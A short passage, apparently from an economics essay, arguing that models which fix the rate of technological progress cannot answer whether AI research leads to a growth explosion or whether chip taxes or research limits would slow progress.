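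For some questions, though, fixing the rate of progress determines the answer in advance. A model can't show whether AI research leads to an explosion if neither technology nor compute responds to AI. It also can't show that taxing chips or limiting AI research would slow progress, since progress continues at the same rate whatever people spend.
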